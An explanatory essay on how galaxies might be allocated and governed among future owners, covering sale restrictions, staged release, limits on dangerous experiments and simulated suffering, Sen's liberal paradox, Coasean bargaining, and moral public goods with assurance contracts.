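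The plots that stayed under restriction instead gained more owners with each generation, because heirs inherited them jointly. In 1987 the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent. Galaxies are large enough to divide many times, but heirs would still face Heller's problem of too many vetoes if they had to agree on a single plan.

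Another American law, passed in 1971, turned out better. Congress gave Alaska Natives shares in new regional and village corporations and barred them from selling for 20 years. Shortly before the ban expired, Congress extended it unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it, and hardly any corporations have done so. Treaty drafters could copy this rule and let holders decide as a group whether to allow sales, once they understood what their shares were worth.

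### Releasing the galaxies in stages

The critic's other remedy is to leave most of space without an owner for now. According to the critic, AI 2040's supplement considers a similar plan, in which people would distribute 10 per cent of resources immediately, 10 per cent after a century, 10 per cent after a millennium, and so on.

Delaying most of the allocation lets people correct mistakes. If the first census wrongly excluded AIs, or a few buyers quickly took over the first portion, officials could change the rules before distributing the remaining 90 per cent. *How to make the future better* similarly recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary.

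A few galaxies pass out of reach each year, so a delay of a thousand years would lose only a few thousand of the 20 billion. But if each wait were ten times as long as the last, the final 10 per cent would come after ten billion years, when most of today's reachable galaxies would be too far away for a new launch. Sending caretaker probes ahead before anyone has chosen an owner could solve this. At 80 per cent of light speed, a probe takes 12.5 million years to travel 10 million light years, while a radio message takes 10 million. People on Earth would therefore have up to 2.5 million years after launch to choose an owner and send instructions that arrive by the time the probe does. Forethought would rather hold back the probes until people have settled the rules, which avoids trusting millions of caretakers to wait.

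The critic would divide space by distance instead. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, and a later competition or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light years. The first shell contains only about ten million stars, so hundreds of people would have to share each star. More than two thousand nearly empty shells separate the Milky Way from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Volume grows so quickly with distance that half of the reachable universe lies in the outer fifth of its 16.5-billion-light-year radius. Shells with equal amounts of starlight would avoid rounds with almost nothing to allocate.

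Releasing resources in stages makes promises about them less certain. A government that gave up an early lead in space in exchange for a promise of two and a half galaxies per citizen would get a quarter of a galaxy per citizen now, and would have to trust institutions for thousands of years to deliver the rest. Early winners could use their resources to influence later rounds. One of the critic's readers expects this, because wealthy people can pay for laws that favour them. The critic acknowledges that people could also use their existing resources to enhance themselves before a later contest, and would adjust the rules to keep the contest fair.

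Copying is a more direct way to capture later rounds. Suppose that shares go to whoever is alive in each round, and that 1 per cent of people start doubling their number every ten years by copying themselves. If everyone else's number stays constant, the copiers and their copies make up 91 per cent of the population after a century and receive 91 per cent of the second portion. Trammell and Patel similarly argue that limits on inequality in general would leave the future to whoever has the most children. Officials could remove this incentive to multiply by giving every portion to the people on the original list or their heirs, but then they couldn't use later rounds to include anyone the first census missed.

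The rounds also need their own rule on sales. If people on a fixed list could sell their future portions in advance, buyers could acquire most of space in the first year, and the later rounds would only deliver what those buyers had already bought.

### Comparing the restrictions

| Rule | What it prevents | How people could evade it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale ban | Small holders losing their shares | Sell the matter, or let a buyer program the probe | Useful trades; heirs may have to share one title |
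| Waiting period | Cheap sales by people who are poor or ill-informed | Promise now to transfer later | Useful trades during the wait |
| Holding cap | Very large holdings, however people acquire them | Register galaxies to relatives, companies or copies | Projects that need more than the cap |
| Tax that rises with holdings | Large holders steadily pulling ahead | Hide who owns what, or refuse to pay from far away | Some investment; officials must value every holding |
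| Time-limited lease | Permanent control by the first recipients | Use up the matter early, or lobby for renewal | Long projects; some authority must outlast the lease |

A cap on individual holdings is the most direct protection against extreme concentration. If nobody could own more than 100 average galaxies, there would have to be at least 200 million owners. When Indian states capped farm holdings after independence, many landlords evaded the caps by registering surplus land in relatives' names. People who could copy themselves could do the same with any number of copies, so a cap depends on the same rules about identity as an equal grant.

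A tax would work better on galaxies than on robots, because owners cannot move a galaxy to another country or reduce the number of galaxies by investing less. Trammell and Patel recognise these advantages of taxing natural resources, but doubt that such a tax could do enough by itself, because natural resources now account for only about 5 per cent of world income. However, they expect that share to approach 100 per cent if technology matures and machines fill the available space.

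Drafters could also combine the rules by requiring each person to keep one average galaxy and letting them sell the other one and a half. Then 40 per cent of the total would stay spread across 8 billion people, however much they traded. Everyone would keep enough energy for an extremely long life, and ambitious buyers could still compete for the other 12 billion galaxies.

Leases work badly at this scale unless they are very long. A thousand-year lease on Andromeda would expire more than two million years before the tenant's first probe arrived. The term would have to start on arrival, and a tenant who knew when it ended would have reason to use up as much matter as possible before then. The landlord could limit this in the lease, but any limits on how permanent owners use a galaxy would have to come from law.

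## What an owner may not do

The narrowest law on how owners use a galaxy would only forbid them from causing physical harm outside their property. A broader law would also protect anyone living there, and the broadest would let outsiders prohibit uses they find immoral.

Mara, the ticket holder in the earlier examples, could use her galaxy in four ways that show the differences. She might build a physics experiment that could destroy other galaxies. She might run a simulation full of conscious minds that suffer. She might give the galaxy to a religious society that shuts out all other ideas. Or she might stage enormous pageants that mock other people's faith, with willing performers and no victims.

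| Use of the galaxy | Law against physical harm to outsiders | Law that also protects inhabitants | Law that also enforces outsiders' morals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous experiment | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Suffering simulation | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Closed religious society | Allowed | Allowed if people can leave | Forbidden if enough outsiders object |
| Mocking pageants | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if enough outsiders object |

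### Disasters that spread between galaxies

Millions of light years of empty space would protect Mara's neighbours from almost anything she did. The exceptions are events that could destroy the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation of any size, which Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, calls galactic existential risks. Settling many worlds protects a civilisation against asteroids and nuclear war, because some settlements survive, but not against a disaster that spreads by itself.

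Stone's candidate dangers include self-replicating machines that hunt down inhabited systems, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Another is false vacuum decay, an expanding bubble of destruction that also worries Forethought. Stone guesses that the list covers less than half of the real dangers.

A commenter on Stone's essay, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, objects that people could defend themselves against some of these threats, such as the machines, and that other threats depend on uncertain physics. Stone partly agrees about the machines, but thinks they would be much harder to stop if someone released them in empty space and they had time to multiply.

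The number of settlements matters because a single failure could be enough. Suppose people settle 10¹¹ star systems, about as many as the Milky Way has stars, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of ever causing such a disaster. The expected number of disasters is 10¹¹ × 10⁻⁹ = 100. If the systems act independently, the chance of no disasters is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Keeping the chance of even one disaster below 1 per cent would require each system's chance to be less than one in ten trillion.

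This argument assumes that the disaster is physically possible and that each settlement's chance of being reckless is independent of the others'. If every settlement ran the same AI with the same values, and that design had a one-in-a-billion chance of being reckless, the expected number of disasters would still be 100, but the chance of any disaster would be only one in a billion. Stone accepts that civilisations which converge on the same values would be much safer. Forethought expects them to diverge, as billions of separate societies slowly drift away from their parent civilisation.

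### Whether an experiment could destroy other galaxies

In physics, the vacuum is the state of lowest energy. The state we live in may be a local minimum, like a hollow partway down a hill, with a lower state beyond it. A tiny bubble of the lower state would normally collapse, because creating its surface takes more energy than its volume releases. But volume grows faster than surface, so a bubble above a critical size would expand at nearly the speed of light.

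Stone, Saleh and colleagues asked 105 specialists about this for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents saw a 45.6 per cent chance that our vacuum could decay in this way. They then estimated the chance that, if it could, arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay. The published average for that estimate is 18.8 per cent, but hardly anyone chose a number close to it. Eleven respondents answered zero and five answered 90 per cent or more. Those five alone would bring the average to at least 22.5 per cent, so the published figure seems too low.

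Four of the respondents who answered zero argued that nature would already have triggered the decay if anything could. *Destroying the universe*, an essay on how a civilisation might do it, agrees that the next few generations of particle colliders should be safe, because cosmic rays have collided at energies far above those of any accelerator. But it does not accept that the argument rules out every trigger, because nothing in nature has ever brought a large number of extremely energetic particles together in a precisely arranged state.

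The essay estimates a 25 per cent chance that a galactic civilisation could trigger the decay deliberately. About 10 per cent comes from the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, and 16 per cent from possible instabilities in quantum gravity, which physicists understand much less well. In the Higgs case, creating the bubble would take less than a kilojoule, less energy than a person needs to climb a flight of stairs. It would still be difficult, because the Higgs particles would have to converge precisely on one point as a single coordinated wave. Another possible method uses tiny black holes, but with existing techniques it would need an accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

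These estimates are mostly informed guesses, but they suggest a legal limit. Owners could be free to repeat any collision that cosmic rays have already produced many times without harm, but would need permission for coordinated collisions of many particles. Stone also considers limiting each owner to fewer resources than a disaster would require. That would prevent an owner from building a galaxy-sized accelerator, as long as owners did not pool their holdings, but it would fail if someone found a way to arrange the Higgs particles using few resources.

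Liability for damage, which restrains careless owners on Earth, would be useless here because after a successful experiment Mara could not pay and most of her victims could not collect. According to *Destroying the universe*, only settlers at the frontier moving away at almost the speed of light might outrun the bubble. The law therefore has to prevent the experiment, and even people who want very little government have reason to support that.

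### Suffering inside a holding

A law against harming outsiders would not stop Mara from running the suffering simulation. Even if nearly all owners are decent, one who isn't could cause suffering on a very large scale. If a digital mind needs 20 watts, the light of one Sun-like star could power about 2 × 10²⁵ minds, or more than two million billion for every person alive today.

Forethought lists astronomical suffering among the externalities that one rogue system could impose on everyone else. It fits poorly there, because the simulated minds would bear nearly all the harm and the neighbours may never find out. Forethought suggests that the guardian AIs aboard the probes could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has cut the galaxies off from one another, since a disaster in one could no longer reach the rest. It concedes that suffering would then go unprevented. If the simulated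 minds have rights of their own, they need protection for as long as anyone can run them, whether or not a neighbour remains in reach.

The AI 2040 scenario forbids slavery and torture, but commenters who quote its space supplement point out that much remains undefined. According to the supplement, even a superintelligence might have to think hard about where the limits lie. It raises the questions of which experiences count as negative and whether a painful experience is acceptable if a very good life requires it.

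Every simple definition of torture forbids too little or too much. A definition based on the owner's intentions would not cover an AI that simulates people in detail to predict their behaviour and accidentally creates minds that suffer. It also would not cover a planet of wild animals that starve and eat one another, which Mara may have created because she loves nature. A limit on the intensity of pain would cover both, but it might also forbid childbirth and some religious fasts. An exception for consent would allow the fasts, but Mara could then design minds that consent to anything.

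Slavery raises the same problem. Suppose Mara creates workers who want only to serve her and would refuse to be freed. To call them slaves, lawmakers would have to consider how they came to want this. But parents and religious communities also shape what children want, so lawmakers would need to explain why designing a mind's desires is worse than raising a child in a strict faith. One possible answer is that a child can still change her mind later.

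One commenter asked why the treaty's negotiators would use superintelligent advisers only for these definitions. If the AIs were good enough philosophers to define torture, they could probably settle most other moral questions with a little more time, and the negotiators could wait for the answers. The commenter also doubted that philosophical skill comes automatically with superintelligence. If it does not, the first definitions will contain mistakes. Forethought worries that a broad, hard-to-change code might block moral progress, and that a narrow one would let people do terrible things legally. A treaty could begin by banning the infliction of severe, prolonged pain that victims would stop if they could, and add less obvious cases later.

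### The right to leave

The law could let inhabitants judge for themselves what counts as abuse and leave, rather than defining every form of it in advance. Robert Nozick built the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) on this idea. He argues that people differ too much for any single community to be best for everyone, so his utopia is a framework in which people can found whatever communities they like and anyone may move out. A central authority prevents communities from attacking one another and enforces the right to leave.

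Communities inside the framework can be far stricter than a liberal state. Mara's religious society could ban novels and require prayer five times a day, provided that adults had chosen to join and were free to leave. Competition is supposed to keep such places tolerable, because members will move to a better community if theirs takes more from them than it gives.

An owner whose machines do all the work loses little when people leave, and she can create new inhabitants to replace them. Nozick noticed a similar problem in his thought experiment about people who imagine worlds and their inhabitants, and he did not let them stipulate that the inhabitants most want to live there. The owner of a galaxy could actually create inhabitants with that desire, and then nobody there would ask to leave.

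Children are a problem even without such engineering. Nozick says children must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, but acknowledges that a community may think it vital that they don't. Commenters on AI 2040 disagreed about how long a community could keep its children ignorant. One doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years, and thought few people would combine strict orthodoxy with careful planning for superintelligence. Wei Dai replied that this takes no planning, because once one believer uses an AI assistant to stay faithful, others will copy them to prove their own loyalty.

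The more optimistic commenter admitted that a rule against brainwashing would be hard to write, and suggested banning permanent commitments by people who have no idea what they are giving up. That would protect the founders of the religious society, who could still bind themselves after learning about the alternatives. Their great-grandchildren never made that choice, so the rule should also stop people from making permanent commitments for others.

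People who want to leave also need somewhere to go. The nearest large galaxy may be millions of light years away, and as space expands, most galaxies will eventually have no reachable neighbour outside their own group. Treaty drafters could therefore reserve part of each holding as free territory. If Mara gave up one star in a thousand, emigrants would have 100 million stars in a galaxy like the Milky Way, and she would keep the other 99.9 per cent. Digital people could travel there by radio. The law would also have to cover their backups, because an owner could let someone go and then restart a copy made before that person asked to leave.

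### Sen's conflict between liberty and unanimity

A religious society whose members could really leave would satisfy Nozick, but not UmamiCuboid, who regards it as a serious loss if the galaxy could have been put to much better use. The pageants raise the same issue more clearly, because outsiders' only objection is that they dislike them. If that dislike counted, it could easily outweigh any owner's wishes. If each of 8 billion people disliked the pageants a millionth as much as Mara enjoys them, their total dislike would be 8,000 times her enjoyment. A law that added up preferences this way would forbid nearly every unpopular use, including most religions.

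Most people would say that some choices belong to the owner, whatever others think. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) gives the example of whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which should be up to you even if a majority cares about it. The paper then shows that even a very weak version of this liberty can conflict with a preference that everyone shares.

The proof uses three requirements. A society must be able to choose whatever preferences its members have. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society must rank it higher. And at least two people must each have one pair of outcomes that they alone decide between. In Sen's example, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. They rank the possibilities as follows:

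| Rank | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would be even more pleased to see Prude forced to read it.

1. Prude decides whether Prude reads the book or nobody does, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
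2. Lewd decides whether Lewd reads it or nobody does, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

The ranking is circular, so whatever outcome society chooses, another ranks higher under one of the requirements. If society respects both people's liberty, Lewd reads the book, although both would have preferred Prude to read it.

The same thing happens if the two protected choices have no outcome in common. Suppose Mara decides between *w* and *x*, and her neighbour between *y* and *z*. Mara prefers *w* to *x*, the neighbour prefers *y* to *z*, and everyone prefers *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*. Then *w* beats *x*, *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, and *z* beats *w*. If both people decided between the same pair, they would contradict each other whenever they disagreed. So however the two private choices are assigned, some set of preferences causes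 the problem.

Such a conflict can easily arise between the owners of two galaxies. Suppose Mara stages her pageants and her neighbour runs choirs that curse her, and each would give up their own show to stop the other's. If both do as they like, both shows go on, although both owners would prefer neither.

Nozick replied that rights settle certain matters, such as what Lewd reads, rather than ranking outcomes, and that society chooses only among what remains. This removes the contradiction, but the two people still end up with an outcome that both like less than an available alternative. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to trade their rights away. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to. However, Prude would be tempted to stop reading once Lewd had given up the book, so someone would have to check that Prude kept the promise.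 Two galaxy owners who made such a trade would need similar supervision over millions of light years.

Sen concluded instead that a unanimous preference should not always decide the outcome. The economist Julian Blau showed in 1975 that the two-person conflict arises only if people care more about each other's choices than about their own. Giving such meddlesome preferences less weight can therefore protect liberty, and Sen hoped people would learn to respect one another's choices.

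That works well for the pageants, but it causes a problem for the suffering simulation. In Sen's framework, a person who objects to torture in a distant galaxy is as meddlesome as one who objects to a rude play. Anyone who discounts only the objection to the play needs a reason other than outsiders' preferences. The obvious one is that the simulation has victims, which brings the argument back to the rights of the inhabitants.

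### Bargaining instead of rules

Gibbard's solution suggests that a treaty could leave out most prohibitions and let people negotiate. Ronald Coase made the classic argument for this in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). One of his cases is a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Suppose the machinery is worth 100 to the confectioner and quiet is worth 150 to the doctor. If the confectioner has the right to make noise, the doctor will pay somewhere between 100 and 150 to stop it. If the doctor has the right to quiet, the confectioner will not pay enough to buy it. The machinery stops either way, and the law determines only whether the doctor has to pay. Coase emphasised that this holds only if bargaining costs nothing, which is rarely true.

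Goldstein and Salib expect it to become much closer to true. They describe externalities as failures to bargain, and think that AI will make it cheaper to detect fraud, monitor compliance and make binding promises. Where bargaining still failed, AI could measure the damage so that governments could tax it accurately. They also doubt that harms will grow with population, because most harms are local. The effects most likely to reach everyone are good ones, such as scientific discoveries, which become more valuable as more people can use them.

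This is a strong argument for leaving the pageants to negotiation. If outsiders hate them enough, they can pay Mara to stop, and if nobody will pay, their dislike is probably mild. Someone would have to collect the money from billions of people, each hoping that others would pay, but little is lost if the collection fails.

An experiment that could cause vacuum decay is harder to leave to a market. Vacuum decay would need to happen only once, even if Goldstein and Salib are right that harms almost never affect everyone everywhere. The neighbours would have to reach an agreement with every owner capable of causing it, and the last few to agree could demand an enormous price. Distance also causes delays that AI cannot reduce. An offer sent from the Milky Way to Andromeda would take 5 million years to get a reply. A tax doesn't help either, because there is no sensible rate for an act that would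 leave no one alive to collect the tax.

Bargaining can also reward threats. If outsiders would pay 100 to prevent a suffering simulation that costs Mara 1 to run, she can profit by preparing to run it, even if she has no other interest in it. Once outsiders pay her, other owners will copy her. If the law forbids the simulation, she cannot charge outsiders for not running it.

### The price of secrecy

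Negotiations before the first launch would avoid the problem of distance, because everyone would still be close together. In an online debate about owning galaxies, one commenter predicted that such negotiations would not produce full ownership. An owner who could exclude everybody could also hide what happened inside the galaxy, and other people might reasonably fear torture simulations. They would demand a great deal in return for accepting this, so most owners would prefer to allow a limited audit, which could prove that the galaxy contained little suffering and reveal nothing else. The commenter compared this to owning a dog, which the law lets people buy but not torture.

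Suppose, with invented numbers, that complete secrecy is worth 1 to Mara. Suppose also that the other negotiators think one secretive owner in a hundred would run a torture simulation, and that they would give 1,000 to prevent it. They will ask her for at least 10 to allow secrecy, so she accepts the audit instead. Other harmless owners do the same, so anyone who still insists on secrecy looks more suspicious, and the amount they ask for rises towards 1,000.

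Under this argument, people who respect private property might still agree to limits on it. The argument is less comforting for people who value privacy for its own sake, because they would have to give up as much as someone with terrible plans. Another participant doubted that audits would work, since owners could falsify the audits they controlled and outsiders could abuse theirs.

Who holds the rights when negotiations start also matters. If Mara's title already includes secrecy, the others have to pay her to give it up, and they may fail to organise the payment. If the galaxies begin as common property, she has to buy secrecy from them. Coase's reasoning implies that both routes lead to the same result when there are no transaction costs. The commenter who proposed the audits was not convinced that they would, and preferred to start with common ownership in case some coordination failures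 were permanent.

### Victims who do not exist yet

The audit protects simulated minds only because the other negotiators happen to care about them. Suppose the simulation is worth 10 to Mara, outsiders would pay 2 to prevent it, and it would contain a trillion minds in agony. Under free bargaining, the simulation would run because outsiders would offer Mara less than it is worth to her. Economists would call this result efficient because no negotiator could be better off without making another worse off.

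The minds cannot take part in the bargaining. They do not exist when the negotiators draft the treaty or when Mara buys her computers. Once she switches them on, they own nothing they could offer her, and she controls whether they can speak to anyone else. She may also have designed them to accept whatever she proposes. Making bargaining easier does not help anyone in this position, because these obstacles would remain.

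Goldstein and Salib discuss a milder version of the problem: people today may invest too little for future generations. They hope that people who live for thousands of years will pay for new technology because they expect to use it themselves, and that later generations will be able to use it too. But they accept that such people would often prefer investments whose gains they can keep. At best, long lives would prevent neglect of future people, but they would give an owner no reason to avoid creating minds whose suffering is useful or entertaining to her.

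Courts already appoint guardians to represent unborn beneficiaries when a family wants to change a trust, and a treaty could similarly appoint one for future minds. This guardian could only object unless given a fund, and would have to spend that fund on paying owners not to torture simulated minds, which would invite more threats. The guardian would therefore need a veto over such simulations and would have to be barred from selling that veto. In practice, this is the same as forbidding the simulations before launch, when the computers' future owners still need everyone else's agreement to get their galaxies.

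## Paying for what many people value

A law against torture would stop Mara from running the suffering simulation, but it would not make her use the galaxy for anything that other people value. She might fill it with copies of herself. A million other owners might do the same, even if they would all also like happy new civilisations to exist somewhere. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calculates how much such owners could gain by pooling their resources, and the result is the strongest economic argument for joint control of things that individuals own.

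### A thousandfold gain

Suppose that a million people own one galaxy each. Each owner can spend theirs on private projects, such as simulations of themselves, or on a shared good that all of them want to exist. Each owner values spending on their own private projects 1,000 times as much as equal spending on the shared good, and places no value on other people's private projects. Their preferences are linear, so doubling either kind of spending doubles its value to them.

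Mara values a galaxy devoted to her own projects at 1 and a galaxy devoted to the shared good at 0.001. If she alone switched her galaxy to the shared good, she would lose nearly all of its value to her. But if all million owners switch, the shared good gets a million galaxies, which are worth 1,000 to her. Every owner gains a thousandfold without having to become less selfish.

Much of the benefit comes from small contributions. If every owner gives 1 per cent, Mara keeps private projects worth 0.99 to her and gets 10,000 galaxies' worth of the shared good, which she values at 10. She is about 11 times as well off as before.

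A public good is something people can benefit from without paying for it, such as street lighting. The shared good in this example is a moral public good, because people benefit only in that they want it to exist. Forethought's present-day examples include poverty relief, animal welfare and protection against human extinction, although people may also have personal reasons to want some of these. The idea suits distant galaxies particularly well, because most owners will never visit theirs and can get little from them except the knowledge that something they approve of exists there.

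### Friedman's poor and Christiano's peasants

The economist Milton Friedman described the same problem in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), quoted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Friedman on Philanthropy*. Poverty distressed him, so he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to give "provided everyone else did", but give less without that assurance. Friedman used this argument to defend a negative income tax, under which the government tops up low incomes.

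Friedman's son David later argued that if nearly everyone wants to feed the hungry, some kind person will do so without help from politicians. Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, answered with an imaginary kingdom of 1,000 nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about all the peasants together as much as about himself. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth only one cent to him, so he keeps it. A tax that takes a dollar from every noble gives the peasants $1,000, which is worth $10 to each noble, so all the nobles would vote for it.

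On Christiano's assumptions, a noble does best with a tax rate of about 45 per cent, and at 90 per cent he is barely better off than with no tax. Christiano concludes that the argument supports redistributing roughly half of income, but not rates near 99 per cent.

One commenter under *Moral public goods* objected that some people are much more generous than others, so the most generous quarter might pay for everything voluntarily. That could happen in a small group. In the kingdom, however, a noble has to care 1,000 times as much about the peasants to give his first dollar as to support the first dollar of tax. The factor equals the number of taxpayers, so it would be a million for the million galaxy owners, and few people are a million times more generous than their neighbours.

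### How this differs from other moral trades

Moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral goals. For example, one owner wants as much pleasure as possible in her galaxy, and another wants as much freedom as possible in his. She could make her society a little freer while losing almost no pleasure, and in return he could make his a little happier.

If both owners have linear preferences, such a trade can at most double what each of them has, because the best outcome is two galaxies that are ideal by both standards. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred owners to find one kind of society that was nearly ideal by all their different standards, and there probably isn't one. Owners who already want the same shared good can all build it without designing a compromise, and the gain grows with every owner who joins.

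### The full model

Forethought's more detailed model adds basic needs, which people can satisfy fairly cheaply. Each person's satisfaction is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is the person's spending on basics, such as food and shelter, y is spending on private projects, and g is everyone's combined spending on the shared good. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend.

What people buy depends on how much one more dollar adds in each category. A dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls as x rises. A dollar spent on private projects always adds 0.025, and a dollar spent on the shared good adds 5 × 10⁻¹², which is 5 billion times less.

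1. One ruler owns everything. The ruler buys basics until another dollar adds only 0.025, which happens at x = $400. All the rest goes to private projects.
2. Everyone has $10,000 and acts alone. Each person makes the same comparison and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects.
3. Everyone has $10,000 and they act together. When Mara gives a dollar, so do the other 10 billion people, so her dollar adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05. That is twice what a private project offers. Basics are worth more than 0.05 per dollar only up to x = $100, so each person spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good.

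| Who decides | Basics | Private projects | Shared good | Satisfaction of each owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| 10 billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Pooling is worthwhile only if the number of contributors times 5 × 10⁻¹² exceeds 0.025, which requires more than 5 billion contributors. People would want to pool nothing below that number, and all they had left after basics as soon as it was passed. The change would be more gradual among real people, because some would care more about the shared good than others.

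The gain here is about twofold, compared with a thousandfold in the first example. In both cases it is roughly the number of contributors divided by how many times more they value their private projects. If 10 billion contributors valued their private projects a million times more, the gain would be 10,000-fold. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and a few billion somewhat plausible. The size of the benefit depends almost entirely on these ratios, which are guesses about the wishes of people who do not exist yet.

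The same arithmetic gives a new reason to care about who ends up owning the galaxies. If people sold their shares until only a thousand owners remained, those owners would pool resources only if they preferred private projects by less than a thousand to one. Dividing humanity into many independent states has a similar effect. If people preferred private projects by a million to one, a state of 50 million people that taxed only its own citizens would gain 50-fold, compared with 10,000-fold from a common tax. Forethought therefore recommends wide ownership combined with one government, or a few, that can collect taxes.

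### Why each owner would rather not pay

Suppose everyone has agreed to contribute, but Mara secretly keeps her money. She returns to spending $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects. The shared good shrinks by $9,900, which lowers her satisfaction by about 0.00000005 units.

| Mara's choice | Everyone else contributes | Nobody else contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 505 | 10 |
| Keep the money | 755 | 260 |

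Mara does better by keeping the money, whatever the others do. Everyone else has the same reason to free-ride in this way, and if they all do, each gets 260 instead of 505. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with billions of players who all want the same thing. The contributors can't punish Mara by withholding the benefit, because she only wants the shared good to exist.

Governments solve this problem today by taxing everyone. Under a similar tax, Mara could devote part of her starlight to the shared good without moving the energy to another galaxy, as long as someone could check that she did. If people had exactly the preferences in the model, they would all vote for a tax of 99 per cent. Mara's title would then give her little more than a right to basic comforts. Anyone who wants private ownership to give people more than that has to reject some of the model's assumptions or accept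 a less valuable future.

Social pressure is a gentler alternative. Friedman thought it could be enough in small communities, but Forethought doubts that it works beyond groups of hundreds or thousands, and social norms that require the wrong thing are hard to change. Kolstad (2011), in *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences*, notes that standard theory, which assumes self-interest, implies very low contributions or none, while experiments find considerably more cooperation. Those results are encouraging for modest gifts, but nobody has tested whether people would give up most of a galaxy to avoid disapproval.

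### Contracts that depend on other people signing

Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people could give without being compelled to. If everyone prefers to give as long as others do, they can sign a contract to give only if the others do too. Economists call this an assurance contract.

A contract that requires every signature gives Mara a good reason to sign, because her refusal would cancel the deal. But such a contract easily fails when there are many owners. If each of a million owners has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, perhaps out of spite or confusion, the contract succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, it practically never succeeds.

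The drafters could require only 90 per cent of owners to sign, but then each would hope to be among the other 10 per cent. Forethought models this with 1,000 people who value the shared good 1 per cent as much as private projects. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1, and $900 goes to the shared good. For simplicity, Forethought assumes that contributions above $900 are wasted.

Mara's signature makes a difference only if exactly 899 others sign. The contract then brings her $9 of value for $1, a net gain of $8. If 900 or more others sign, her signature costs her $1 and achieves nothing. If fewer than 899 sign, the contract fails and she pays nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

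8 × (chance that exactly 899 others sign) = chance that at least 900 others sign

This happens when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract then succeeds about a third of the time. The table applies the same method to larger groups.

| People | Value of the shared good compared with private projects | Value to each person per $1 paid | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
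| 1,000 | 1% | $9 | 33% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | $900 | 81% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | $90,000 | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | $900 | 0.1% |

Forethought gives the chance in the last row as 0.001 per cent, but its equation yields a probability of about 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. The 81 per cent chance is for the million galaxy owners in the first example, so contracts could work fairly well there. With a hundred million people who stand to gain just as much per dollar, a contract would almost always fail, because each signature is much less likely to be decisive. Whatever the group's size, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs because nobody expects others to.

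The drafters could ask only 900 people, chosen by lot, to sign. Each signature would then be decisive, but a single refusal would again cancel the deal. Another variant, the dominant assurance contract, pays signatories a small reward if the contract fails. That makes signing slightly more attractive, but not to people who expect the contract to succeed without them.

Quadratic funding rewards projects that have many supporters. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so 10,000 gifts of $1 bring it $100 million, while one gift of $10,000 brings only $10,000. A matching fund has to cover the gap between the donations and the payout, and Forethought does not see who would supply that fund without taxes. A donor could also split $10,000 among 10,000 copies of herself to get the full match.

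### Whether superintelligent negotiators would help

Easy bargaining and binding promises do not give people a reason to join a deal that will go ahead without them. Forethought initially shared Goldstein and Salib's hope that AI would bring both.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, separate the decision to join a negotiation from the negotiation itself. People may choose not to join even if everyone who does can bargain for free. In their model an efficient outcome is possible, but very small transaction costs are enough to prevent it. They also describe a form of coercion that would restore efficiency.

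*Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008) gives an example in which two people would each rather let the other pay for a public good. They have 3 and 4 units of wealth, and a scheme charges each according to how much they value the good. The first person's satisfaction is 4.2 if both join and 5.2 if only the second person joins. The second person's is 5.8 if both join and 6.1 if only the first does. Saijo and Yamato prove that schemes of this kind cannot guarantee that everyone has a reason to join, and that the cases in which they work disappear as the group grows.

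Voluntary schemes may still achieve something despite these results. *Contributing or free-riding?* finds that some stable group of contributors always exists in its model, though it usually provides too little. When Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game with real people, making participation voluntary reduced efficiency less than the theory predicts, especially in larger groups, but the players still fell short of full efficiency. Saijo and Yamato's proof covers schemes in which people decide once, and Forethought has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds. In such a scheme, owners might give a hundredth of their galaxy at a time and stop if too many others dropped out. They would have to complete the rounds before launch, while they can still exchange messages quickly.

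### Changing one's values to avoid paying

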